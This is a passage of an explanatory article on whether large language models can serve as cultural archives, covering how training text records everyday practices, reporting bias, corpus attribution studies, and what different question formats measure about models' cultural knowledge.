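# Large language models as cultural archives: how well their stored knowledge matches what people do

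## What it means to call a language model a cultural archive

Large language models are computer programs that learn to write by processing large amounts of text, much of it from the web. A good deal of that text, such as recipes, wedding plans, advice columns and complaints about neighbours, is about ordinary life. The models can therefore answer questions about how people in a given place eat, marry, work or mourn, and since about 2020 a field of research has grown around testing those answers. Some researchers now treat the models as a possible source on culture. One example is *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (Tonga, Liu and colleagues, 2026), whose title supplies the term "cultural archive". Whether the term fits depends on what a model retains from its training and what people expect of an archive.

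### How a language model holds facts

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Given "In Spain, people usually eat dinner at", it might assign a high probability to "nine", a lower one to "eight" and almost none to "blue". These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers stored inside the program. A fairly small model has seven billion parameters.

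In pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning, the program works through its training text and adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. In symbols, it lowers

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Spain appears nowhere in this formula, only text about Spain. If the text is wrong about when Spaniards eat, training pushes the model towards the wrong hour just as firmly.

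After pretraining, a model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example answers and ratings of its own answers. This stage seems to add little knowledge. According to research reviewed in *The Future of Facts* (2026), models learn new facts slowly through later training and can become more prone to false statements, and such training may mostly teach them to use what they already learned in pretraining.

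A language model can complete "The capital of France is" correctly and still pick the wrong city from a list. In a well-designed knowledge base, by contrast, every way of asking for a fact leads to the same entry. The picture of models as knowledge bases caught on after 2019, when *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* examined which facts they could supply with no extra training. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes that paper as the first systematic study of the question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested the picture by following 230 simple facts, such as capitals and official languages, through the training of two open models. They asked for each fact in six formats, including fill-in-the-blank and multiple choice. If there were a single store, a model that could produce a fact in one format should also produce it in any other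 format it could already handle. For about half of the fact-and-format pairs they tested, it did not. In four other models, they found small sets of parameters whose removal damaged one fact in one format but left the same fact largely unharmed in other formats.

Encoded knowledge is information held in a model's parameters after training, whether or not a given question brings it out. Elicited knowledge is what the model states in reply to a particular question, in a particular language and format. Researchers can observe encoded knowledge only through a probe, meaning a standard question or measurement, so one failed probe is weak evidence that the knowledge is missing.

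### What counts as culture, and why it usually means a country

Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, reviewed 90 papers on culture in language models and found none that explicitly defined "culture". Papers that describe it at all tend to treat it as the way of life that distinguishes one group from others. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, borrow a more useful definition from anthropology, in which culture is a system of meanings, values and practices that a group shares. The group can be any size, and *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) allows for a nation, a town or a group of fans.

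Most studies define culture implicitly, through their choice of dataset. Adilazuarda and colleagues describe two kinds of proxy that stand in for an explicit definition. A demographic proxy identifies the group, for example by country, language or religion, and a semantic proxy identifies the subject matter, such as food or etiquette. Region was the demographic proxy in 37 of the 90 papers, language in 35, and both in 17.

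Researchers use country to represent culture mostly because it is convenient. Surveys already sort their data by country, a prompt can name a country in a word, and a researcher who wants to cover fifty cultures has few alternatives. Few people in the field are happy with this. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reviews the limitations acknowledged in 57 papers. Of these papers, 36% used nationality, and many of their authors conceded that nations are political units with a lot of internal variety. *CuBEs* (2026) notes that national averages hide differences in class, gender, religion and ethnicity. For example, a night nurse in Bilbao and a retired farmer in Almería both count as "Spain".

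### Four things a question about dinner could mean

If someone asks a model when people in Spain eat dinner, the answer might describe a practice, a reported practice, a norm or a value. Checking each requires different evidence.

A practice is what members of a group actually do, in this case the hour at which they sit down to eat. The best evidence is a record of behaviour. Spain's national statistics institute, INE, runs a time-use survey in which people keep a diary of their day. From the diaries it can calculate the share of people who did a given activity, separately for working days and weekends. For 2002–03, INE also tabulated the share of people doing a given activity at the start of each hour. It ran the survey again in 2009–10 and planned a third round for 2024–25. Such data give a spread of hours instead of a single time such as nine o'clock, as well as the prevalence of a practice,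 which is the share of a population that follows it.

Reported practice is what people say they do when surveyed. In *Número habitual de comidas en un día laborable* (2015), a table from CIS, Spain's public polling institute, 50.4% of respondents said they usually ate three times on a normal working day, 26.1% said four and 16.5% said five. The table covers how many meals people eat, not when they eat them, but its wording shows a difficulty with reported practice. "Usually" and "normal" encourage people to describe their habits as more regular than they are, so someone who skips dinner every Tuesday may still answer "three".

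A norm is a shared judgement of how acceptable a behaviour is in a given situation, for example whether it is all right to invite guests to dinner at half past six or to telephone a family at ten at night. Diaries of what people do aren't enough to identify a norm. If hardly anyone dines at half past six, people may consider it odd, or they may still be at work. To find out, researchers have to ask people to rate the behaviour.

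A value is more general. It is something people consider important across many situations, such as eating in company. Mercasa (2008), the company behind Spain's wholesale food markets, reported that the midday meal and dinner were the most social meals of the day. A person can care a great deal about eating in company and still eat alone in front of the television most nights. The World Values Survey, an international questionnaire that many tests of language models use as a benchmark, mainly measures values. A model could match the survey's answers closely and still contain no information about when people eat.

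Surveys and diaries leave out the reasons. For those, researchers turn to local informants, people who describe their own community. Anthropologists call an outsider's "people of type X do Y" a thin description, and an account that includes the participants' own explanations a thick one. An informant in Seville can explain that dinner is late because lunch was late. But informants are few, and they disagree. Cultural consensus theory, the method Pothugunta and Lalor use, is one way to pool their answers. It first gives each respondent $n$ a competence score $c_n$, which is high when that person's answers correlate with the pattern that the others share. The consensus answer to question $m$ is then a weighted average,

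$$\tilde{y}_m = \frac{\sum_n c_n R_{nm}}{\sum_n c_n},$$

where $R_{nm}$ is the answer respondent $n$ gave. "Competence" here means agreement with the consensus and nothing more. The method also measures how much of the agreement a single shared pattern explains, which matters because in a country with two distinct groups the average may describe neither.

Much of the research on models relies on a quicker source, the judgments of annotators from the culture, who mark a ready-made statement as right or wrong or supply the reference answer to a quiz question. An annotator who marks "Spaniards eat dinner at ten" as right is reporting that it sounds right to her, not how many people do it, and she may be thinking of the practice, the norm or the stereotype. The choice of annotators also matters. Those in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) identified with the culture in question but lived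 in English-speaking countries.

These distinctions are rarely clear in the text that models learn from. The travel guide TouchScreenTravels says that dinner in Spain usually begins around 9pm, and later in summer. The advice is for visitors choosing a restaurant. It may be good advice, but it doesn't measure when people eat at home.

### What an archive offers that a model does not

The Society of American Archivists defines archives as records created or received by a person, family or organisation and preserved for their continuing value. These records are by-products of other activities. For example, a hotel kept an order book in 1962 so that it could feed its guests, and a historian can now use it to work out when they ate.

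The International Council on Archives' *What are archives?* lists four qualities that make archives trustworthy. Authenticity means a record comes from the person and time attributed to it, reliability means it represents its subject accurately, integrity means it is complete, and usability means people can access it. The Council also warns against treating an archive as objective truth, since every record reflects the outlook of whoever made it. Historians can use biased records because they know where the records came from. The InterPARES Trust's *provenance* entry in a dictionary of archival terms defines provenance as the relationship between records and those who created, kept and used them. A reader who knows that a hotel clerk wrote the order book in 1962 to control costs can judge what it can be used for.

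In *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024) compare how archivists and language model developers select material. Both choose what to keep, and archivists try to document how they chose. Developers do much of the selection with automatic filters, seldom explain their choices in detail, and mostly record little or nothing about where each text came from. Practice varies a lot among developers. The makers of ROOTS, a collection in 59 languages, published a search tool for it, whereas OpenAI never released WebText, the collection it used to train GPT-2.

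Desai and colleagues compare archives with the training text, but a model is one step further from an archive. Pretraining blends the influence of an enormous number of documents into one set of numbers, and the model's answers don't identify the documents behind them. A University of Virginia protocol starts from the point that this "cannot realistically be reversed". Authors Alliance's *Library and Archives 101* (2026) quotes the protocol and disputes how much control archives should therefore claim. A sentence from 1995 and one from 2023 can also both push the model towards "nine", and the answer doesn't show either date. A model can be asked for its source, but its reply is more generated text, which also needs checking.

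A model lacks provenance and dates for its individual statements, and outsiders usually can't inspect the selection of texts behind it. It is very easy to use, since anyone can ask it a question in plain words. The comparison with an archive is hard to make when a model answers from its parameters alone, but it changes if the model can search. Finn and Khosrowi (2025), in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’*, discuss assistants that answer from an index of a real archive, where readers can still check the records.

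### The modest claim and the strong one

"Models are cultural archives" can mean two things. The modest claim is that models encode a large amount of cultural knowledge. If so, they can suggest questions for an interviewer or warn a translator about a likely blunder, with someone who knows the place checking the result. The strong claim is that their output can serve as a record of a culture, so that a person could cite it as evidence of what people do without going to ask them. Tonga and colleagues themselves advise against treating what they extract as a formal dataset, and MBZUAI's *AI models are becoming cultural archives* (2026), an article from the university where part of the team works, calls such archives "unreliable ones". (The view of models as "cultural technologies" belongs with the arguments for and against their use as evidence.)

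The modest claim could be true and the strong one false. To get from one to the other takes five premises.

1. *Training text records what people do, and training retains it.* Neither half is obvious. Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*, point out that common sense often goes unspoken and unwritten, because people assume that others share it. Few Spaniards write down that they had dinner at the usual time. The next section, "How practices reach the training text, and what is left out", tests this premise.

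2. *Questioning brings out what was retained.* Elhelo and colleagues give a reason for doubt, since the format of a question can decide whether a fact appears. The tests are in "Ways of questioning a model about a culture, and what each one measures" and "Knowledge a model holds but does not show".

3. *The answers are true of the people named, including how they differ from others.* "Spaniards eat dinner in the evening" is true and tells a reader nothing about Spain. It lacks cultural specificity: it holds almost everywhere. A model could also get the Spanish hour about right and still misjudge the gap between Spain and Norway. Three sections bear on this: "How accurate models are about everyday life in particular places", "Extracting a written record of culture from a model" and "How well models estimate differences between societies".

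4. *They are true of the time in question.* *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) has a clean example from football. That Argentina's men were world champions was true from 2022 until the 2026 final, and a model trained before the final goes on saying so. Customs change with no final whistle. In a survey on eating out by AECOC (2025), a Spanish trade association, 29% said they had moved their lunches and dinners earlier. Any text from before the shift still says what it said. "Whether models know how cultures change" takes up this premise.

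5. *A user can tell which answers to trust.* Premises 3 and 4 need not hold for every single answer. Real archives contain mistakes and forgeries, and historians use them anyway because provenance gives them a way to catch some of the errors. A model's user needs something else that does the same job, such as a confidence score that tracks accuracy, or an independent source to check against. But if every answer needs checking against an independent source, that source is the record and the model is a way of finding it. "Arguments for and against using model output as evidence about a culture" deals with this one.

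## How practices reach the training text, and what is left out

For the first premise to hold, a practice has to get through four steps. Someone does it, someone writes about it, the page enters a corpus (the collection of text that developers train a model on), and the model learns something from the page. A family in Zaragoza who eat an omelette at twenty past nine on a Tuesday will probably never write about it, though some of them might if something unusual happened, such as the pan catching fire.

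### Why ordinary life goes unwritten

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) use "reporting bias" to mean the gap between how common something is and how often people write about it. They counted phrases in roughly a trillion words of web text from about 2006. "Was late" appeared about fifteen times as often as "was on time" (368,922 times against 23,997), and "murdered" nearly five times as often as "hugged". The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, but plane crashes appeared in the web text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

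Their explanation is that people try to be informative, so they leave out what a listener already knows, and that they prefer subjects that interest them. A Spaniard who would never mention the usual dinner hour to her neighbours might well mention it to a Norwegian exchange student. Explicit statements about ordinary customs should therefore come disproportionately from text written for people from other countries, such as travel guides, expat forums and advice for newcomers.

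Ordinary facts also get into text indirectly. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that they normally sleep every day. Gordon and Van Durme recommend using such sentences as a partial remedy for reporting bias. A complaint that dinner wasn't ready until half past eleven similarly implies that it is usually earlier. A language model trains on every token, including these hints, so reporting bias probably affects it less than it affected older programs that collected explicit statements.

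But we can't tell from a hint like this whether 60% or 95% of households have eaten by ten. Counting repetitions doesn't help much either. Gordon and Van Durme describe an evaluation of 480 general statements that a program called Knext had extracted from text. Judges preferred statements that Knext had found at least twice to those it had found once, but further repetitions made little difference.

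### A sample of culture shock

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CultureBank*, built a database of customs from what people post on TikTok and Reddit. It is far smaller than a pretraining corpus, but they documented each step, so readers can see where ordinary life is left out. For the TikTok part, they collected 34,000 posts and 720,000 English comments from 2019 to 2023 with the hashtags "#culturaldifference" and "#cultureshock". They list as a limitation that people often post only when something surprises them, so the database may overstate striking differences, leave out mundane life and reinforce stereotypes.

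The later steps have the same effect. A classifier discarded almost half the comments as not about culture. A language model, Llama-2-70B, then extracted customs from the rest, with instructions to exclude practices common to many cultures. Shi and colleagues grouped similar statements, dropped groups with fewer than five, and instructed a second model to summarise each remaining group, keeping only the dominant opinion where opinions conflicted. This left about 12,000 descriptions. Social norms and etiquette account for 13% of them, household and daily life for 2%, and punctuality for about half a percent.

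Every description carries an agreement level, which is the share of grouped comments that agreed with the statement, not the share of people who follow the practice. The entry that Norwegians eat sweets only on Saturdays has a level of 0.8, meaning that about 80% of the comments in its group agreed, and a group needs only five comments. The quality check doesn't establish how common a practice is either. Annotators checked whether they could find related information online, and they could for 93% of the sampled TikTok descriptions, but a popular exaggeration would also pass that test.

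A skewed source can still be useful. After further training on the database, the model Mixtral-8x7B gave answers closer to those of survey respondents in different countries, and its average similarity score rose from 79.5 to 81.8. This supports the modest claim somewhat but does little for the strong one, because a model can move closer to survey answers without learning how many Norwegian children wait until Saturday.

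### What people write and what they do

Even when people write about their ordinary habits, their accounts may be wrong. Jerolmack and Khan (2014), in *Talk Is Cheap*, use the term "attitudinal fallacy" for the error of inferring what people do in a situation from what they say about it. In their oldest example, from the 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. Of the 251 hotels, restaurants and campgrounds they visited, one refused to serve them. When LaPiere asked the same businesses six months later whether they would accept a Chinese guest, only one said yes.

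LaPiere's proprietors behaved better than they said they would, but a more recent study by Pager and Quillian found that employers behaved worse. In a survey that described a hypothetical black applicant with a criminal record, employers' answers implied that they would call back 61.7% of such applicants. When such people actually applied, employers called back 14.7%. Because the gap can run in either direction, it would be hard to correct written accounts by a standard amount.

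Jerolmack and Khan also describe a small Kansas town where residents publicly agreed that drinking was wrong and the town voted to stay officially dry, though many of them drank moderately at home. A corpus of the town's newspapers and sermons might record this norm very well, but it would be a poor record of how residents drank.

The article annoyed sociologists who work with interviews. In *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, Lamont and Swidler (2014) reply that whether attitudes match behaviour is too narrow a question, and that researchers should ask what each method is good for. Cerulo (2014), in *Reassessing the Problem*, also tries to moderate the critique. Tavory (2020), in *Interviews and Inference*, later recounts the argument that talk is a kind of action, and that the stories people tell are essential for understanding how they see themselves.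 This seems right, and it fits the distinctions between practices, norms and values. Talk is good evidence of what people approve of and care about, but weak evidence of what they did, for example at dinner.

How weakly talk predicts behaviour depends on the subject. Jerolmack and Khan accept that talk can stand in for behaviour where someone has shown that it predicts behaviour, and they cite studies of voting in which the correlation reaches 0.85. Glasman and Albarracín (2006), in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, pooled 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants. Attitudes predicted later behaviour better when they were easy to recall and stable over time, and direct experience of the subject also helped. That is a reason to trust a woman's post about her own breakfast more than her opinion on how she would treat a guest she has never had. However, it is a stretch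 to apply findings about attitudes to descriptions of habits, and people who post online select themselves, whereas researchers choose whom they interview.

### Who does the writing

People seldom think that what they do in their own kitchens is worth explaining. Outsiders notice what locals take for granted, but they mostly see restaurants, offices and other people's weddings, and they tend to write in another language. Text in the local language isn't always about local subjects either. *Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) summarises earlier work which found that, among common Arabic training sources, the Arabic Wikipedia leaned furthest towards Western subjects.

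Haneda, Kishinami and colleagues (2026) tested in *WikiOriginQA* whether it matters that local knowledge has reached English. They assumed that a subject belongs to the culture whose Wikipedia covered it first, so an article that appeared in Japanese before any other language counts as Japanese. A manual check supported this for 96 of their 108 Japanese questions. They had GPT-5, a 2025 model, write questions from such articles in eight languages, and in English for comparison, then translated the non-English questions into English. GPT-5 correctly answered 65% of the questions from English articles, 41% of those from Afrikaans, 27% from Japanese and 11% from Georgian.

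GPT-5 did much better on Japanese subjects that also had an English article, getting about half of 19 questions right, which implies roughly a fifth for the other 89. Translation doesn't explain the gap, since it persisted when GPT-5 received the questions in Japanese (68% with an English article, 37% overall). But Haneda and colleagues point out that questions about subjects with no English article may simply be harder. A painter with an English article is probably more famous in Japan too, so more Japanese pages will mention him. Their design can't separate this from the effect of the English article itself. The automatic marking also rejected 14 correct answers, mostly because of spelling, among the 79 Japanese answers it marked wrong. Counting them as right would raise GPT-5's score on Japanese from 27% to about 40%.

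The study is also limited because its questions are mostly about things with names, such as painters, political parties and rivers. Everyday practices, such as how parents in a particular town put their children to bed, rarely have Wikipedia articles. If models do this badly on topics that have articles, they may do worse on those that don't, but *WikiOriginQA* doesn't test that.

Oral traditions reach the training text only if somebody writes them down. Yokai, the supernatural creatures of Japanese folktales, began in oral lore, but an artist in 1776, twentieth-century folklorists and the manga artist Shigeru Mizuki have since put them on paper. In *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?*, Tsutsumi and Jinnai (2025) gave 31 models 809 multiple-choice questions about yokai. Models with substantial training on Japanese text did better than mainly English ones, and some of the best were English-centred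 models that developers had further pretrained in Japanese. So a written tradition can reach a model that trains on the text, but only in its written form. Tsutsumi and Jinnai note that the tales themselves vary but that the documented information has one right answer, and they discarded 42 questions for lack of a reference.

Rathore studied three Indian traditions, including the Pabuji epic, which performers in Rajasthan still sing. Claude Sonnet and Gemini produced 54 short stories, and a program scored their similarity to published English versions. For Bengali folktales, the standard of authenticity was a collection published in 1883. On average, the stories were closer to the intended tradition than to the other two, but they also resembled each other across traditions more than Rathore had expected. Prompts in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali lowered the scores, though the use of English versions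 for comparison may partly explain this. With only 54 stories, the results are suggestive at best.

### From the corpus to the model's answer

To see what a model retains, researchers need to search the text it learned from, and few developers allow that. For *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) used OLMo-7B, a small open model whose training text anyone can search. They used the version without post-training, a step that can change which countries a model mentions. For each of 110 cultures, they had the model complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", 300 times for food and 300 times for clothing. They then searched the training text for each food and garment in its answers.

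Their method starts with single documents. A document supports a link between a culture $C$ and an item $S$ if it mentions the two close together and is mainly about $C$. To measure the second condition, they compute

$$d_{\mathrm{SNR}} = \log_2 \frac{n_C}{n_{\text{other}} + \epsilon},$$

where $n_C$ counts mentions of the culture, $n_{\text{other}}$ counts mentions of all other cultures, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A page with six mentions of Japan and three of other cultures scores about 1. Any score of 0 or more passes if the culture and the item appear within 2,048 tokens of each other. A score between −1 and 0 passes only if they are within two sentences.

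Li and colleagues then calculate the share of documents containing $S$ that support the link with $C$, and compare this share across every culture for which the model produced the item. If one culture's share is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average, they call the item memorised for that culture. (If the model produced the item for five cultures or fewer, they choose the culture with the highest share, provided that share reaches a minimum.) Biryani meets this test for India, but roast turkey doesn't for any culture.

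They sort the remaining items into three groups. Diffuse items appear for at least half of the cultures and have no special link to any of them. In cross-culture generalisation, a model gives one culture an item it memorised for another. In weak association, it gives a vaguer version of a memorised item, such as "robe" for "kimono".

| Type of association | Example | Share of food answers | Share of clothing answers |
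|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | Miso soup for Japan | 4% | 1% |
| Cross-culture | Kimono for South Korea | 11% | 4% |
| Weak | "Long top" for India's salwar | 5% | 3% |
| Diffuse | Chicken, jeans | 79% | 91% |

Memorised items make up 46% of the distinct foods that OLMo-7B named, but only 4% of its food answers, because it gave the diffuse ones repeatedly. The share of answers varied widely between cultures, and was about 42% for Mexico and zero for Trinidad. The more documents mentioned a culture, the more foods the model had memorised for it (a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match). For clothing, 65 of the 110 cultures had no memorised item at all. The model mostly borrowed items from cultures with many documents for its answers about cultures with few.

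The test rewards distinctiveness, so the 96% in the table should not all be read as failures. Rice could hardly count as memorised for Vietnam, however many pages describe Vietnamese people eating it, because so many pages describe other people eating it. Li and colleagues regard diffuse answers as undesirable because they are uninformative, but grant that they aren't necessarily wrong. Such answers may even describe practice better, since a Japanese neighbour on an ordinary evening is more likely to be wearing a T-shirt than a kimono. But the model seems to produce "T-shirt" because the word is extremely common, not because it has learned what people in Japan wear, and it would probably give the same answer for a place where nobody wore them.

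The evidence is also correlational. Nobody retrained OLMo-7B without the biryani pages to see whether it would stop mentioning biryani, and results for one small model may not hold for much larger ones. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that everything in the training text will appear in a model's answers.

More training text doesn't always improve a model's performance. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, asked models to pick out names of places, foods and people from short passages in Arabic and in English. In Arabic, Llama-3.3-70B found 96% of Western place names and 81% of Arab ones. In English translations of the same passages, it found about 99% of both. To explain the gap in Arabic, they counted how often each Arab name appeared in a large web corpus, as a stand-in for training data that developers keep private. Models generally did best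 with names of moderate frequency. They could do poorly with very rare names, but their accuracy also dropped noticeably for names that appeared more than a million times.

Many of those very frequent names are ordinary Arabic words. "Makloube" is a dish but also means "flipped", so most of its appearances are unrelated to food, while "lasagna" in Arabic letters refers only to the dish. The name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane is similarly ambiguous, because it is spelled like the Persian word for "weight" and models train on both languages. Accuracy was lowest for names that a model encodes as a single token, as it often does with common words. Part of the apparent preference for the West therefore comes from confusion between word meanings. Naous and Xu tested whether models can recognise a name in a passage, not what they know about the dish, but their result is a reason not to judge what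 a model has learned by counting how often a word appears in its corpus.

### What the text should record well, and badly

Customs with a name, a date or a set of instructions, such as festivals, dishes, wedding clothes and forms of address, are probably the best documented in text. People write about them because they care about them or because somebody needs to know how to do them. A recipe is about as good as written records of a practice get, but it records how to make a dish, not how often people make it. Rules that newcomers break are probably also fairly well documented, from the newcomers' point of view.

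The training text probably records norms better than practices, because people state, argue about and defend norms in public. They do this mainly for conduct that attracts comment, which may be why models judge norms about kissing and flirting more accurately than norms about talking or reading (discussed in "How well models estimate differences between societies").

Text is probably least informative about routines that nobody remarks on, habits that people hide or misdescribe, and the lives of people who write little or whose language has little text online. It rarely shows how common a custom is, even for the customs it covers best. A model could learn from a thousand posts about Norway's Saturday sweets that the custom exists, what it involves and how parents justify it, but the number of posts wouldn't show how many families keep to it.

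## Ways of questioning a model about a culture, and what each one measures

The second premise is that questioning a model brings out what it retained. This depends on the probe, which can range from filling in one missing word to writing a whole story.

The table shows how a model might answer questions about breakfast in Andalusia, in southern Spain, when asked in different formats. All the answers and numbers are invented. In this example, a diary survey found that on working days 45% of adults there have toast with olive oil, 25% biscuits or cereal, 20% only coffee, 2% churros (fried dough, popular with visitors) and 8% something else. The model learned about Andalusian breakfasts mainly from travel writing.

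| Format | Question | Model's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a blank | "In Andalusia, people usually have (blank) for breakfast" | "Toast", or "churros" after an adjustment | Right, or wrong |
| Multiple choice, foreign options | Toast with olive oil, miso soup, rice porridge, or pancakes with maple syrup? | Toast | Right |
| Multiple choice, local options | Toast with olive oil, churros, potato omelette, or cured ham? | Churros | Wrong |
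| Short answer | "What do people in Andalusia usually have for breakfast on a working day?" | "Churros" | Wrong, unless the list of local answers includes it |
| Estimated shares | "What percentage of adults have each of these?" | Churros 50%, toast 30%, biscuits or cereal 10%, only coffee 10% | 48 points too high for churros |
| Internal activations | Researchers decode the numbers behind the short answer | "Seville, churros, olive oil, Portugal" | No right answer to compare |
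| Free writing | "Describe a nurse's breakfast in Jaén before an early shift" | A fluent paragraph about churros and hot chocolate | 2 out of 2 for language, 0 for accuracy |

### Filling a blank

The oldest of these formats suits models that predict missing words. *GeoMLAMA* (Yin, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) contains 3,125 prompts on 16 concepts, such as the colour of a traditional wedding dress. They cover the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya, in English, Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Swahili.

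The models could choose only from a list of candidates, which combined the right answers for all five countries with some wrong ones of the same kind. For each candidate, Yin and colleagues calculated how probable the model found it in the blank. But "knives" might beat "chopsticks" in a sentence about China just because "knives" is a more common word. They therefore subtracted the score that the same candidate received when the prompt named no country:

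$$s_e = \ell_e - \ell'_e,$$

where $\ell_e$ is the average log probability of the tokens in candidate $e$ when the prompt names the country, and $\ell'_e$ is the same quantity when it doesn't.

In the breakfast example, suppose "toast" scores −2.0 with Andalusia in the prompt and −2.1 without it, while "churros" scores −2.6 and −5.0. Toast has the higher raw scores, but subtracting the second score from the first gives 0.1 for toast and 2.4 for churros. This adjustment removes the advantage of common words, though it also favours what is distinctive about a place over what is usual there.

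Some prompts had more than one right answer. The staple foods of Iran, for example, were rice and bread, so the test scored the model's top two candidates, and a model that chose noodles and rice got one point out of two. Most of the 11 models scored between 30% and 40%, which was 2 to 15 points better than guessing. Those models are now only of historical interest, but unlike some later tests, this one allowed several right answers and included four paraphrases of every prompt, because small changes in wording can change the result. Its evidence about the countries was limited, though, because Yin and colleagues checked the answers by surveying only 33 people across all five countries.

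### Multiple choice

Multiple choice is popular because a program can mark it instantly. Its obvious weakness is guessing. If a model knows the answer to a share $p$ of the questions and guesses blindly among $k$ options on the rest, its expected accuracy is

$$a = p + \frac{1-p}{k}.$$

If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer to a four-option question, a score of 70% means that it knew 60% of the answers. If it can always rule out two wrong options before guessing, the same score means that it knew only 40%.

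Wrong options in multiple-choice tests of culture are often easy to rule out because they come from other cultures. In the multiple-choice part of *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a shared competition on everyday knowledge, each of the four options represents a different country or region. This is an easy way to get realistic wrong answers, but a model can choose toast for Andalusia just by recognising that miso soup is Japanese. The format then measures whether the model can match a practice to a country, which is much easier than stating what people there usually do.

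Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, made wrong options harder to eliminate. They used questions from BLEnD, a collection about everyday life in different countries, and took one wrong option from a country in the same region. A question about a popular family game in China might offer yutnori, which is Korean. Three open models with seven or eight billion parameters got between 35% and 44% right. The same models got 46% to 48% on open-ended BLEnD questions. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of questions weren't identical and one model often declined to choose an option, but it suggests that the difficulty of multiple choice depends largely on the wrong options.

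Guessing is also less likely to succeed when a model has no ready-made combinations to choose from. *MyCulture* (2025), a test about Malaysia, includes questions that ask a model to match items from two lists and write out the pairs. Someone who matches four dishes to four states at random has a one in 24 chance of getting them all right, compared with one in four on a multiple-choice question with four options.

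None of this helps measure how common a practice is. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, the correct option is the one that received the most votes from the region's annotators, so a practice chosen by three of five annotators counts as much as one chosen by all five. Toast would be the correct answer for Andalusia even though 55% of adults in the invented survey have something else. Annotators also flagged questions with more than one correct option for removal. This makes the quiz fairer, but it probably removes some of the customs that vary most within a region.

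A low score sometimes reflects the question more than the model. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026) examined a version of NormAd, a test of whether behaviour in a short story fits a country's norms. The correct label is "neutral" when the norm being tested has no bearing on the story. Models scored low overall when the prompt named only the country, partly because it left out the information that made a story neutral. They did no better than chance at telling whether the norm applied, while their judgments of whether behaviour conformed to it declined far less.

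The question format can even change the kind of mistake models make. *ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 3,323 norms, some universal (such as the ban on torture) and others specific to one of 49 countries. When models had to label each norm as universal or specific, they typically erred by calling universal norms specific. GPT-4.1 did so for 70% of the universal norms. This mistake nearly disappeared when models instead had to answer yes or no, separately for each of four countries, to "Is this norm specifically tied to [country]'s culture?" But in this format, Llama 4 Maverick linked a third of the specific norms to at least one wrong country.

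It is debatable whether these answers are wrong. For example, Liang and colleagues assign the norm against sticking chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice to China, but people in Japan avoid it too. A model that answers yes for both countries might therefore be showing more knowledge than the test allows for. Still, the two formats, each read alone, would suggest opposite conclusions about how these models go wrong.

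### Short answers

A short-answer question offers no options to eliminate, so the model has to produce "toast" itself. Marking is harder, because someone must decide what counts as the same answer. "Bread with oil" is right, but a program that looks for "toast" will reject it, as happened to some of the Japanese answers in *WikiOriginQA*. The mark also depends on which local answers the test accepts. "Churros" is wrong if only the most common answer counts, but right if any annotator's answer counts and at least one of them wrote "churros". A fairer rule might give each answer credit in proportion to the share of locals who gave it, but with only a handful of annotators those shares would be crude.

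Models usually score lower on short-answer questions than on multiple-choice ones. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) measured this gap on questions about news rather than culture. Multiple-choice accuracy exceeded free-response accuracy by an average of 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 points for GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model. For GPT-5, the gap reached 32 points on questions in Arabic. Stronger models therefore seem to depend less on seeing the answer options, but not equally in every language.

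### Estimating a survey average or a distribution

Researchers can also ask a model to reproduce survey results. One way is to have it answer as a person from a given country would, for example by rating the importance of family from 1 to 10. Another is to ask what share of people would choose each response. The score is some measure of the distance between the model's figures and the survey's. (The measure for whole distributions comes up in "Whether models know how cultures change".)

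A model's answers can be close to survey results without showing how countries differ. For example, if three countries score 40, 50 and 60 on a scale and a model answers 50 for all of them, its average error is under 7 points. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries lay very close together, near the middle of nearly every scale. Its scoring therefore takes into account both how far the answers are from the survey and how far they depart from the global average.

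Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind such comparisons: that a model's agreement with a culture is a stable property rather than a product of the test's design, that agreement on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model take a particular culture's perspective. They concluded that survey-based tests have significant limitations and need routine checks of whether the results hold when the set-up changes.

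Most of these surveys also measure values rather than practices. Asking a model what share of adults had toast this morning would directly test its knowledge of prevalence. This format is probably the most useful for testing the strong claim and the hardest for a model, since training text rarely includes information about how common anything is.

### Reading internal activations

All the formats so far rely on the model's answer. Yu and colleagues' method, Culturescope, examines activations, the numbers a model calculates while it processes a text. Unlike parameters, activations change from one question to the next. Culturescope has three steps.

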